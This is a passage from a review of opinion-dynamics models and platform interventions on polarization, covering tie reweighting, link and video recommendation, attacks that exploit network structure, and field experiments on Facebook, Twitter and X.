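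This probably explains the odd result on Reddit. Suppose each person has 22 ties within their group and 10 to the other group, for a total of 32, Reddit's average, and the limit is ε = 0.5. The administrator's best move is to cut the weight of the cross-group ties by 89% and spread the removed weight evenly over ties within each group. If opinions stayed fixed, disagreement would fall from 45 to 5. But opinions then drift apart, so disagreement settles at 212 and polarization rises about 41-fold. If ε were 0.57, the administrator could separate the two groups completely, and disagreement would drop to zero.

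The initial consensus is strange, though. With ten cross-group ties, a person whose innate opinion is 1 expresses an opinion of 0.05, so two groups of committed opponents express nearly neutral opinions because they have each other in their feeds. If real contact moderates people less than this, cutting it off will also raise polarization less.

### A penalty on concentrated weights

As a simple remedy, Chitra and Musco propose that the administrator minimize disagreement plus a penalty of γ times the sum of all squared weights. When a person's total weight is fixed, the sum of squares is lowest if the weight is spread evenly, so the penalty discourages large shifts onto a few ties. With γ = 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4% at any ε, and disagreement by at most 5%. The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) presents this remedy as a way to limit filter bubbles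 while "barely affecting disagreement".

Comparing the penalty with disagreement suggests a less encouraging explanation. If Reddit's 8,969 ties each have a weight of 1, the penalty, which counts each tie twice, starts at about 3,600. In this model, disagreement cannot exceed a quarter of the number of users, which is 139 for Reddit, and it must be far lower near consensus.

The administrator's choices depend on how much each term changes when it adjusts a tie. Adding a little weight to a tie of weight 1 raises the penalty at a rate of 0.8 and disagreement at a rate equal to the squared gap between the two people's opinions. Because the users were close to consensus, that squared gap averages at most about 0.003 for two random Reddit users and 0.033 for two random Twitter users. The penalty therefore rises at least 280 times as fast as disagreement on Reddit and 24 times as fast on Twitter.

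An administrator with this objective mainly evens out weights. If it can adjust only existing ties, equal weights already minimize the penalty, so it will leave the network almost unchanged. If it can also create ties, as the formal definition allows, it will spread everyone's exposure across the whole network, which reduces polarization in this model whatever happens to the disagreement term. Neither case shows that a platform can pursue agreement without polarizing its users. The administrator also failed to lower disagreement, which rose by 5%. A fairer test would use a γ of around 0.001 on Reddit or 0.01 on Twitter, where both terms would influence the result.

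The remedy would also be weakest in networks that are already polarized, where people need it most. If a network has split into camps at −1 and 1, the squared gap across a cross-group tie is 4, five times the penalty's rate, so the administrator would go back to cutting those ties.

### When users and creators respond

In Chitra and Musco's model, only the administrator changes the network. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* uses an economic model of feeds and supports their conclusion for fixed networks, where curation increases the polarization of what people consume. The effect is less clear when curation also changes how many friends people follow and how good the content is.

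Bhalla and colleagues let users drop ties themselves. In each step of their simulations, 10% of the removable ties disappeared, with ties between people who disagreed more likely to go, and an equal number formed between people with a contact in common. Polarization rose sharply only when both rules operated. It rose very slowly if the new ties were random and barely changed if the removals were random. A platform's friend suggestions can therefore have the same effect as the administrator without using any information about opinions, as long as users drop contacts they disagree with. Making 5% of ties permanent, as family or work ties might be, limited the rise and kept the network from splitting.

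*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model to content creators, who also shift toward the views of their audience, while users move toward both their friends and the creators they see. A recommender that always picks the closest match to a user's opinion leads creators to form clusters. The paper's alternative also takes into account people up to *d* steps away in the user's social network. A larger *d* produces fewer clusters but less satisfied users. The clustering measure compares a person's distance to their own cluster with the distance to the next one, so it ignores scale. Two tight clusters very close together would score as high as two at opposite extremes, so the result doesn't show that polarization changed.

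The administrator's effect also depends on how people react to distant opinions. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) uses a bounded-confidence model, in which people ignore posts whose opinions are more than a set distance from their own. The study simulated 500 users who each followed about 15 others and saw 10 recommended posts at a time. Users sometimes unfollowed an account they disagreed with and followed the author of a recommended post they agreed with. The study ran 1,024 scenarios 36 times each and compared recommendations based on similar opinions with those based on shared contacts.

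When opinions and ties changed at comparable speeds, opinion-based recommendations tended to sort the network into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart. Without reposting, runs that sorted this way still almost always ended in consensus. With reposting, a substantial share ended polarized, and users replaced their contacts 34% more often. Among the runs that reached consensus, opinion-based recommendations kept temporary polarization lower. This differs from Chitra and Musco's result because of the rule for updating opinions. If people ignore views far from their own, showing them such views has no effect, but a chain of nearby views can draw them together.

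### A feedback loop with human readers

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested the platform's half of the loop on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). They gave participants a ranked list of ten news articles about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum, and asked them to click on one. Participants could then say whether they would like or share it.

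In a first experiment with 432 people, moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. Readers favored articles that matched their own position. Centrists and people with extreme views clicked on such articles 1.5 to 2 times as often as chance would predict. People at the two extremes liked or shared about half of what they read, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

In the second experiment, the clicks of 1,534 participants updated the rankings that later participants saw. One version counted all clicks equally and showed everyone the same list. The other kept separate rankings for readers on the left, center and right, and gave an article 1 point for a click, or 101 if the reader also liked or shared it. Under the second version, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. For right-leaning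 readers, extreme-right articles climbed from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

This supports the assumption that an engagement-seeking platform ends up showing people more of their own side, though the mechanism is partly different. The ranking rule rewards likes and shares rather than agreement, and people with extreme views like and share more. The experiment changed personalization and the engagement reward together, so only D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations separate the two, and there personalization had the stronger effect. Each topic and version had only three independent rankings, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as one observation. The experiment measured what people clicked on, but not whether their opinions then changed, as the other half of the loop requires.

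### Agents built from language models

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) replaced the averaging rule with language models. Each of 100 simulated users had a stance on remote work and a level of stubbornness, both described in words. At each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post, and a language model updated each recipient's stance.

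Recommendations either added 200 permanent ties to a network of about 250 people or showed each post to four extra people. The researchers chose the new contacts by shared connections alone, or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion. They measured polarization as the average squared deviation, which can't exceed 1 here. Polarization ended at 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with each of the four kinds of recommendation.

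But the recommendations also led agents to read more posts. To separate the two effects, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each simulation with recommendations once its agents had read as many posts as those in the baseline, after 113 steps on average. The increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. The largest increase, which came from showing posts to extra people with similar opinions, fell by about a third. The remaining increases are uncertain because they are averages over ten runs whose results varied by about 0.15. No condition recommended people at random, which would have shown whether the selection rule mattered.

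These increases are much smaller than the 700-fold rise, but the agents' polarization started at 0.64, so it could not have doubled. The agents could also become polarized without a recommender, because they often moved in directions that the Friedkin-Johnsen model rules out. After reading a post from the other side, they moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. After reading a more moderate post from their own side, they became more extreme in about a fifth of cases.

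Such reactions undermine the claim that ties within a group don't matter. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues built three networks of two opposing groups, with 20 agents each and the same probability of cross-group ties, and varied only how densely each group was connected internally. Polarization changed differently over time in each network. The networks were small and only one had each density, so chance differences in their cross-group ties may have contributed.

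Wording also mattered. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post without changing its stance, the share of opposing agents who moved toward the author fell from 53% to 27%. A tie weight can't represent this difference, because the same author reaches the same reader equally often either way. It is unclear how closely the agents resemble people. They had no memory from one post to the next, and two of the three language models drifted slightly toward one side of the issue regardless of what they read.

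## Adding a few ties between people who disagree

Rácz and Rigobon study a planner who minimizes only polarization and can change the ties between at most *k* pairs of people, giving each tie any weight up to a maximum. This allows large changes to a few ties, whereas planners who reweight follows or topics make small changes to many.

In Rácz and Rigobon's simulations, every tie has weight 1, and the planner adds half as many ties as there are people. Each tie connects two people, so the average person gains one contact. On the Twitter network, the planner adds 274 ties, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 860 digits. Nobody can compare every choice, so they add one tie at a time and recompute everyone's opinions after each addition. They compare three rules for picking the next tie with a baseline of random picks.

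### Two rules that use people's opinions

The disagreement-seeking rule joins the two people whose expressed opinions are furthest apart among all pairs without a tie. Chitra and Musco's administrator does the reverse.

The steepest-fall rule joins the pair for whom a little added weight would lower polarization fastest. Rácz and Rigobon derive this rate, and it depends on two gaps between persons *i* and *j*:

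rate of fall = 2 (zᵢ − zⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ), where y = (I + L)⁻¹ z

The first gap is between the opinions *i* and *j* express now. The second is the gap that would remain between them if everyone's expressed opinion became their innate opinion and the averaging ran again. The second run accounts for the people around *i* and *j*, whose opinions also shift when a new tie moves the two toward each other. The effect on polarization across the network therefore depends on whether those shifts also reduce it. If the two gaps have opposite signs, the new tie raises polarization.

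This can happen with only three people. In one example, their innate opinions are 0, 0.4 and 1, which Rácz and Rigobon also use, and persons 1 and 3 start with a tie of weight 1. The planner can then add a second tie of weight 1.

| Ties | Expressed opinions | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 only | 0.333, 0.400, 0.667 | 0.0622 | 0.1111 |
| 1–3 and 1–2 | 0.350, 0.375, 0.675 | 0.0654 | 0.1063 |
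| 1–3 and 2–3 | 0.300, 0.500, 0.600 | 0.0467 | 0.1000 |

The average opinion is 0.467 throughout. Joining persons 1 and 2 pulls person 2 down toward person 1 and away from the average. Person 1 moves up slightly and so pulls person 3 down less, which lets person 3 move up, also away from the average. Only person 1 gets closer to it. The formula predicts the rise in polarization because a second run of averaging would put person 1 at 0.444 and person 2 at 0.400, reversing their order. Strengthening the tie between them raises polarization further, toward 0.0683.

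The disagreement-seeking rule avoids the mistake here because it joins persons 2 and 3, who are 0.267 apart, rather than persons 1 and 2, who are only 0.067 apart. But the rule is not guaranteed to reduce polarization in general. Rácz and Rigobon prove that polarization must fall only if the second gap is a large enough fraction of the first.

They also find that a new tie always helps when two people have exactly the same contacts. The tie brings their opinions closer together and leaves everyone else's unchanged, because the two equal and opposite changes cancel out for each shared contact. The gain is small, however. For two people with ten shared contacts, a new tie of weight 1 lowers polarization by about 14% of the squared gap between their opinions.

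### Guarding against the worst case

A platform may not know people's opinions, and a tie that reduces polarization on gun control may not reduce it on health care. The weakest-cut rule uses only the ties. Rácz and Rigobon motivate it with an opponent who chooses everyone's innate opinions to make polarization as high as possible, with the sum of the squared opinions capped at R.

The opponent's best choice is a pattern of opinions that averaging barely changes. For example, if two large groups have few ties between them, giving them opposite views leaves most people in agreement with their contacts while the population stays divided. The spectral gap, λ₂, measures how well a network resists such patterns. It is the lowest disagreement across the network's ties that any set of opinions can produce, provided the opinions average zero and their squares add up to 1. It is zero if the network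 is in separate pieces and large if every way of dividing the population cuts many ties.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, averaging divides the opponent's pattern by 1 + λ₂, and it shrinks every other pattern at least as much. The worst possible polarization is therefore

R / (1 + λ₂)²

and a planner who wants to keep it low should make the spectral gap as large as possible. The opponent's pattern also shows where to add a tie. It gives each person a score, positive on one side of the weakest cut and negative on the other, and the rule joins the two people without a tie whose scores differ most.

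Adding a tie cannot reduce the spectral gap, so it cannot make the worst case worse, even when it raises polarization for the opinions people actually hold. In the example above, person 2 starts with no ties, so the spectral gap is 0 and the worst case is R. Adding the tie between persons 1 and 2 raises the gap to 1 and cuts the worst case to R/4, although it raises actual polarization by 5%.

### Results with one new contact per person

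Rácz and Rigobon tested the rules on the two small networks from Twitter and Reddit, on a network of 1,222 American political blogs from 2004, and on three artificial networks of 1,000 people. One artificial network has two communities with different opinions, one has ties placed at random, and one has a few people with very many ties.

| Network | New ties as a share of old | Polarization before | Random ties | Weakest cut | Disagreement-seeking | Steepest fall |
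|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 7.5% | 0.166 | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Reddit | 3.1% | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Political blogs | 3.7% | 36.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Two communities | 3.6% | 3.53 | 2.58 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Placed at random | 5.0% | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| Hubs | 10.2% | 1.71 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The steepest-fall rule cut polarization by 88% on Twitter and 78% on the blogs. The disagreement-seeking rule did almost as well everywhere, so a planner who knows who disagrees with whom gains little from the extra calculation. Most of the benefit comes from the first ties added. On Twitter, the first 50 ties halved polarization, the next 50 halved it again, and the remaining 174 together roughly halved it once more.

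The gains were smaller on the network with random ties (41%), which has no bottleneck to fix, and on the one with hubs (64%), even though the planner enlarged that network the most. Rácz and Rigobon suggest that hubs weaken the intervention because one more contact hardly changes the opinion of someone who has hundreds, and that person goes on influencing everyone else.

Part of each reduction comes simply from adding ties, however they are chosen. Random ties removed about 40% of polarization on Twitter and the blogs, because in this model any additional contact tends to moderate people and their attention is unlimited. A fairer comparison would lower the weight of each person's old ties to make room for the new one.

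The Twitter result is also small in absolute terms. The typical user's distance from the average opinion fell from 0.017 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change too small to notice. On the blogs it fell from 0.17 to 0.08, which is a meaningful change and took few added ties. The correlations Rácz and Rigobon report between the opinions of linked blogs imply that about 9% of links crossed party lines before the intervention and 13% after it. But the blogs are simply labeled liberal or conservative, with innate opinions of 0 or 1. A conservative blog may link to a liberal one to attack it, and in the model that link still has a moderating influence.

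The weakest-cut rule lowered actual polarization less than the other two rules, as expected, since it ignores opinions. It came close to them only on the network with two communities, where opinions divide along the weakest cut. It does much better in the worst case, which we calculated from the spectral gaps that Rácz and Rigobon report. On Twitter, it reduced worst-case polarization by 78%, compared with 36% for the steepest-fall rule. On Reddit, the disagreement-seeking rule cut actual polarization by 89% but worst-case polarization by only 1%, so a network tuned to one issue can be almost as easy to divide over the next issue as it was before.

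The weakest-cut rule has another advantage if contact with opponents hardens some people's views. On Twitter, it reduced polarization by 55% without making ties between people with opposite innate opinions more common, whereas the other two rules favored such ties.

### Suggesting ties that people will accept

A platform can suggest new ties, through features such as "People you may know", and hope that people accept. Zhu, Bao and Zhang (2021), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, choose which *k* ties to suggest, with the aim of lowering the sum of polarization and disagreement. A new tie of weight 1 between *i* and *j*, as Zhu and colleagues show, lowers the sum by

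(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + rᵢⱼ)

Here rᵢⱼ measures how far apart the two people are in the network. It is the gap there would be between their expressed opinions if person *i* had an innate opinion of 1, person *j* had an innate opinion of −1 and everyone else had 0. It is small if many short routes connect them, and it can't exceed 2.

The formula can't be negative, so adding a tie never raises the sum. In the three-person example, joining persons 1 and 2 lowers the sum from 0.1733 to 0.1717, because disagreement falls more than polarization rises. Wang and Kleinberg (2023) derive the same result in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* and call it surprising. They conclude that the ties platforms suggest to increase engagement may provoke less conflict than people thought.

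The result depends on new ties leaving the weights of existing ties unchanged. If a person's total attention is fixed, a new like-minded contact takes weight away from the person's other contacts, some of whom may disagree with them. The sum can then rise, as it does in Chitra and Musco's model.

Wang and Kleinberg also use the formula to describe the most useful ties. For a known issue, the best tie joins two people who hold very different opinions but are close in the network. The difference in opinion matters far more, since closeness can change the result by at most a factor of three. For issues not known in advance, the best tie joins two people from different clusters who already have good indirect connections. Wang and Kleinberg also simulated two large groups joined by two small bridging groups. New ties within a large group helped least, and ties between the large groups helped most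 when both people already had contacts in the better-connected bridging group.

This is encouraging for platforms, because people tend to accept suggested ties to others who are close to them in the network. To test how compatible the two goals are in practice, Wang and Kleinberg hid 100 real ties from each of the Twitter and Reddit networks and mixed them with 100 to 1,000 pairs of people who had no tie. They tested twelve standard recommendation algorithms, plus a solver that tried only to reduce conflict. Each distributed a total weight of 100 among the candidate pairs, and only weight on real ties counted, on the assumption that people would reject the rest. Each method's score was its reduction in the sum of polarization and disagreement, as a share of the largest possible reduction.

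The results varied widely. On Reddit, one neural network scored as high as 0.95, while a simple measure of shared contacts mostly stayed below 0.2. Some of the more accurate algorithms reduced conflict more, but this is partly a result of the scoring, since an accurate algorithm puts more of its weight on real ties and any added weight reduces the sum in this model. The solver was the worst at finding real ties, yet it usually reduced conflict the most because the few it found were very effective. The ties people are most likely to accept are therefore not the ones that reduce conflict the most.

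Wang and Kleinberg point to another drawback. They define unhappiness as disagreement plus internal conflict. By the conservation law in Chitra and Musco's work, any tie that lowers the sum of polarization and disagreement raises unhappiness by the same amount. This result doesn't show whether real people mind being persuaded, but a platform that needs them to accept its suggestions has reason to find out.

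All of this assumes the averaging rule holds. Wang and Kleinberg defend the rule by citing a survey, according to which the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the only one with predictions confirmed by a sustained line of experiments on people. Many of those experiments involve groups making decisions together, which is very different from strangers meeting through a friend suggestion.

Studies using other models reach compatible conclusions about which suggestions do harm. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) classifies pairs of people by the structure of the network around them instead of by their opinions. In its model, some people move toward members of the other group after contact and others move away, but connecting people in dissimilar network positions still moderated opinions. *How Recommendation Algorithms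 Shape Social Networks* (2026) uses a voter model, in which people switch between opinions instead of averaging them. It compares letting people connect with anyone who shares their opinion with having them choose among friends of friends, as platforms tend to suggest. Choosing among friends of friends led to more polarization and broke the network into many small pieces.

Choosing which ties to add now takes less computation. Rácz and Rigobon's rules take time proportional to the cube of the number of people for every tie added. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, replace the exact calculation with random walks from person to person. At a person with *d* contacts, a walk stops with probability 1/(1 + *d*) and otherwise moves to a random contact. A person's expressed opinion equals the average innate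 opinion of the people where walks from that person stop. Sun and colleagues sample walks from a limited number of people, so they can choose ties without working through the whole network.

### Links between pages and videos

Random walks can also describe a reader clicking from page to page. *RePBubLik* (2021), by Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues, models a network of web pages, each on one of two sides of a topic, where a tie is a hyperlink that a reader clicks with some probability. A page's bubble radius is the average number of clicks a reader starting there needs to reach a page on the other side, up to a limit. An editor wants to reduce the largest bubble radii by adding a few links.

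A new link can point to any page on the other side, because reaching one already counts as success. Only where the link is placed matters. The algorithm favors pages that readers trapped on one side tend to pass through and where they would be likely to click a new link. The version that Haddadan and colleagues tested also avoids repeatedly adding links to the same page.

They tested the algorithm on four sets of Wikipedia articles, three networks of Amazon books and the political blogs. In the Wikipedia articles on abortion, a reader starting from nearly nine in ten pages on each side would need at least five clicks on average to reach the other side. The algorithm reduced bubbles faster than existing methods on most of the networks, and it often left no page that far away. On the political blogs, though, picking at random among the most central pages worked better. A standard recommender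 that links similar pages barely helped and sometimes made things worse. This differs from the result for friend suggestions because a new link to a page on the same side takes clicks from links that lead to the other side.

*Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to the suggestions shown beside a video. The recommender produces these suggestions itself, so the planner no longer has to persuade anyone to accept a tie. Each video has a fixed number of suggestions, and viewers are more likely to choose those near the top. Fabbri and colleagues label every video as radicalized or neutral. A radicalized video's segregation score is the average number of steps a viewer takes from it before reaching a neutral one.

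The planner replaces radicalized suggestions with neutral ones in the same positions to lower the highest score in the network. No list may lose more than a set share of its relevance, 10% in the main tests. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can guarantee a set of replacements that is even close to the best. Fabbri and colleagues therefore make the best single replacement, update the scores and repeat.

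On YouTube data with ten suggestions per video, the highest score started at about 719 steps. Replacing fifty of the more than 315,000 suggestions lowered it by nearly 80%. With five suggestions per video, ten replacements lowered the highest score by over 40%, but it stopped falling after about thirty because the relevance limit ruled out further changes. In networks of news articles labeled reliable or unreliable, twenty replacements lowered the highest score by at least 60%.

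A few changes can have a large effect because a score of 719 describes a nearly closed cluster, which the viewer has only about a 1 in 719 chance of leaving at each step. Suppose the viewer passes through one video every fifty steps, and the planner adds a neutral suggestion there that viewers choose a tenth of the time. The chance of leaving rises by 1 in 500 per step, and the average stay falls from 719 steps to about 295. Adding a few ties between two camps of people has a large effect for much the same reason.

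These scores describe simulated viewers who never stop watching, search for something else or close the page. A drop from 719 videos in a row to 150 would make no difference to someone who watches five. The labels are also crude. Fabbri and colleagues count videos from the "intellectual dark web" as radicalized along with those from the alt-right, and say that a graded scale would be more realistic.

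Editing links between items also changes what counts as success. In Rácz and Rigobon's model, the planner wants to change people's opinions and has to assume that contact does so. Haddadan and colleagues, like Fabbri and colleagues, treat a page's or video's position as fixed and measure only what a person will come across. A platform could check that against its own click records without a theory of persuasion. But the measure can improve without anyone's opinion changing, and it would miss any hardening of views among people who came across opposing views.

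### Using the same mathematics to divide or steer

The formula that shows which new tie lowers polarization fastest also shows which existing tie an attacker could remove to raise it. The attacker would naturally start at the network's weakest cut. *Network disruption* considers an attacker who leaves the ties alone, takes over *k* accounts and changes their innate opinions. The attacker does best by pushing each account's opinion to one extreme or the other, and can raise polarization by at most 3*k*. The attacker doesn't need much information. Taking over the accounts closest to the average opinion often did nearly as much damage as an algorithm that used the whole network and everyone's opinion.

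An attacker may want to win a majority rather than stir up conflict. In *Rewiring the Majority*, Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ask how many new follows it would take to move the median opinion across a threshold of 0.5, so that the majority changes sides.

Adding a tie can reverse a majority even in networks with two-way ties, where the average opinion stays fixed. Suppose three people have innate opinions of 0.45, 0.45 and 1 and no ties, so two of the three are below 0.5. Joining one of those two to the third person with a tie of weight 1 moves their opinions to 0.633 and 0.817. Two of the three are then above 0.5, although the average hasn't changed. Polarization falls by two thirds, from 0.202 to 0.067, and the disagreement-seeking rule would have picked this tie. A planner trying to reduce polarization can therefore reverse a majority without intending to.

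Biondi and colleagues model one-way follows, with each user dividing their attention equally among the accounts they follow. In the main tests on real networks, each update to a user's opinion gives those accounts 80% of the weight and the user's innate opinion 20%. Finding the smallest set of follows that reverses the majority is computationally hard, so they compare shortcuts. One has users just short of the threshold follow accounts well beyond it. Another promotes influential accounts on the desired side.

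| Network | New follows needed, as a share of existing ones | New follows per user |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | at most 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | about 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 27% | 3.6 |

Rácz and Rigobon's budget, counted the same way, is one new follow per user. Reversing a majority in these tests took about 1.5 to 4 times as many. On Twitter, promoting influential accounts was enough, and an outside observer could easily mistake that for an ordinary list of popular accounts to follow. On the political blogs, adding follows reached the threshold, but no method that altered users' susceptibility did.

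None of the attack methods reversed the majority when Biondi and colleagues made the most central Twitter users the most open to influence, because the influential accounts on the desired side no longer held firmly to their opinions. The researchers suggest that platforms or regulators could use the same methods to audit networks and find those in which a few suggested follows could change the outcome. Their figures assume that users accept every suggestion, so a real campaign would have to make more suggestions.

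## Facebook and X experiments that changed whose posts people saw

Researchers can use field experiments to test the assumption that people's views move toward what they read. They change whose posts real users see and then ask those users about their views. The closest test of reweighting, run on Facebook around the 2020 US election, found no measurable change in attitudes.

### Cutting like-minded posts by a third

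Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 consenting American adults. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Facebook showed a randomly chosen half of them feeds that ranked down all posts, political or not, from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning. The experiment removed no friends or follows, so it was reweighting in the strict sense. The demotion was as strong as it could be without nearly emptying some people's feeds.

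A Facebook classifier scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the score for a Page or group was the average for its audience. Sources between 0.4 and 0.6 counted as neither like-minded nor opposing.

| Source of the posts seen | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the freed space went to neutral sources than to opposing ones. On a typical day, people with the changed feed saw about 255 posts, roughly 71 of them from opposing sources, compared with 267 and roughly 55 in the control group. Most of the posts from opposing sources were not political. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, and at that rate the experiment added about one political post from an opposing source a day.

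Surveys after the election covered eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and views on whether the election was fair. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. The largest estimate was an increase of 0.056 standard deviations in how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology. A planner would want a decrease, but the estimate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of 272 subgroup comparisons showed a significant effect either.

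Users partly offset the change. They were more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with each opposing post. If influence depends on attention as well as exposure, tie strengths changed less than exposure did.

### What the averaging model predicts for this experiment

The Friedkin-Johnsen model makes a prediction that can be compared with these results. Suppose two camps are equally far from the center and neutral sources are exactly at the center. In the ordinary feed, the share of like-minded posts exceeds the share of opposing posts by 33 percentage points, so the average post is on the user's own side, at 33% of the camp's distance from the center. In the changed feed, the average post is at 8.3%, which is closer to the center by about a quarter of the camp's distance. The model predicts that the user's opinion will move toward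 the center by that quarter multiplied by the feed's share of each opinion update.

| Feed's share of each update | Shift if one user's feed changes | Shift if everyone's feed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, as with 32 ties of weight 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 50%, as when a user's weights add up to 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The shifts are fractions of the camp's distance from the center. If that distance is about one standard deviation on the survey measures, the experiment rules out the shift in the first row. The second row's shift is about the smallest it could rule out, and the third row's is too small for it to distinguish from zero. The result is therefore evidence against the very strong social influence that many of the Twitter and Reddit simulations assumed. It doesn't refute averaging itself, because a Facebook feed may be a small part of what shapes anyone's politics.

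The last column shows that, in this calculation, changing everyone's feed would have increased the effect by less than a tenth. This addresses the common objection that the experiment treated scattered individuals while their friends' feeds stayed the same. The model is less useful for judging whether three months was long enough. When friends' opinions stay fixed, the user reaches the new resting point in a single update, but the model doesn't specify how long an update takes.

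### Adding sources from the other side

The Facebook experiment mostly removed agreement. Two earlier ones added disagreement directly, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month without telling them what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups with opposing political views. Participants answered ten questions about policy on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

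Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.21 points. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their confidence interval, calculated the same way, excludes a move of more than about 0.03 points toward the conservative account. Neither party showed the attraction that the averaging rule predicts.

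Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every question about the account's posts. Most of the rise in the effect with attentiveness comes from how the estimates are calculated, although Bail and colleagues present it as part of the finding. Each estimate divides roughly the same average effect by the share of people who met a stricter standard of compliance, assuming that everyone else was unaffected.

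The design does not show why the Republicans shifted. They may have reacted to opposing views, to seeing more politics of any kind, or to partisan elites in particular, who are more extreme than ordinary voters. Participants were also paid to read messages they might otherwise have skipped.

In early 2018, 37,494 Facebook users completed a survey for Levy's (2020) *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*. Levy randomly invited some to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets and others to up to four conservative ones, without paying them to do so. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey.

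Compared with people offered outlets on their own side, those offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarization. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, the difference was 0.06. The gap between the parties on the feeling thermometer was 0.58 points smaller among those offered opposing outlets, and 0.96 points smaller among those who subscribed because of the offer. In the United States, that gap grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 points from 1996 to 2016. Part of the difference could come from like-minded outlets raising hostility. A comparison with the control group suggests that the opposing outlets accounted for most of the difference, but that comparison is less reliable because people in the control group were more likely to complete the second survey.

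Participants visited the websites of the outlets they had been offered, but their political opinions did not change detectably. The two experiments do not flatly contradict each other, because Bail and colleagues found some movement away from the other side's views on policy, whereas Levy found less hostility. The sources also differed, as *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out. Levy offered participants news organizations, while Bail and colleagues used a stream of partisan voices.

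Levy also found that after people subscribed to outlets, Facebook's algorithm showed them fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones. A planner who suggests new ties, as Rácz and Rigobon's does, would therefore also have to change the ranking rule, because otherwise the platform may give the new ties very little weight.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Other experiments changed the whole ranking rule, which alters many ties at once. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed with the newest posts first. The samples were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to a summary from Princeton's public affairs school, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Users who were switched spent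 much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. On Facebook, they also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and fewer uncivil posts. After three months, neither issue polarization nor affective polarization had changed significantly.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news afterward, but their polarization didn't change significantly either.

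These experiments and the one on like-minded sources were part of a single project with Meta, which owns both platforms. Under the project's terms, the academic researchers had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication. All three experiments took something away from people who had already been using the platform, often for years.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one.

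Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current events. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization.

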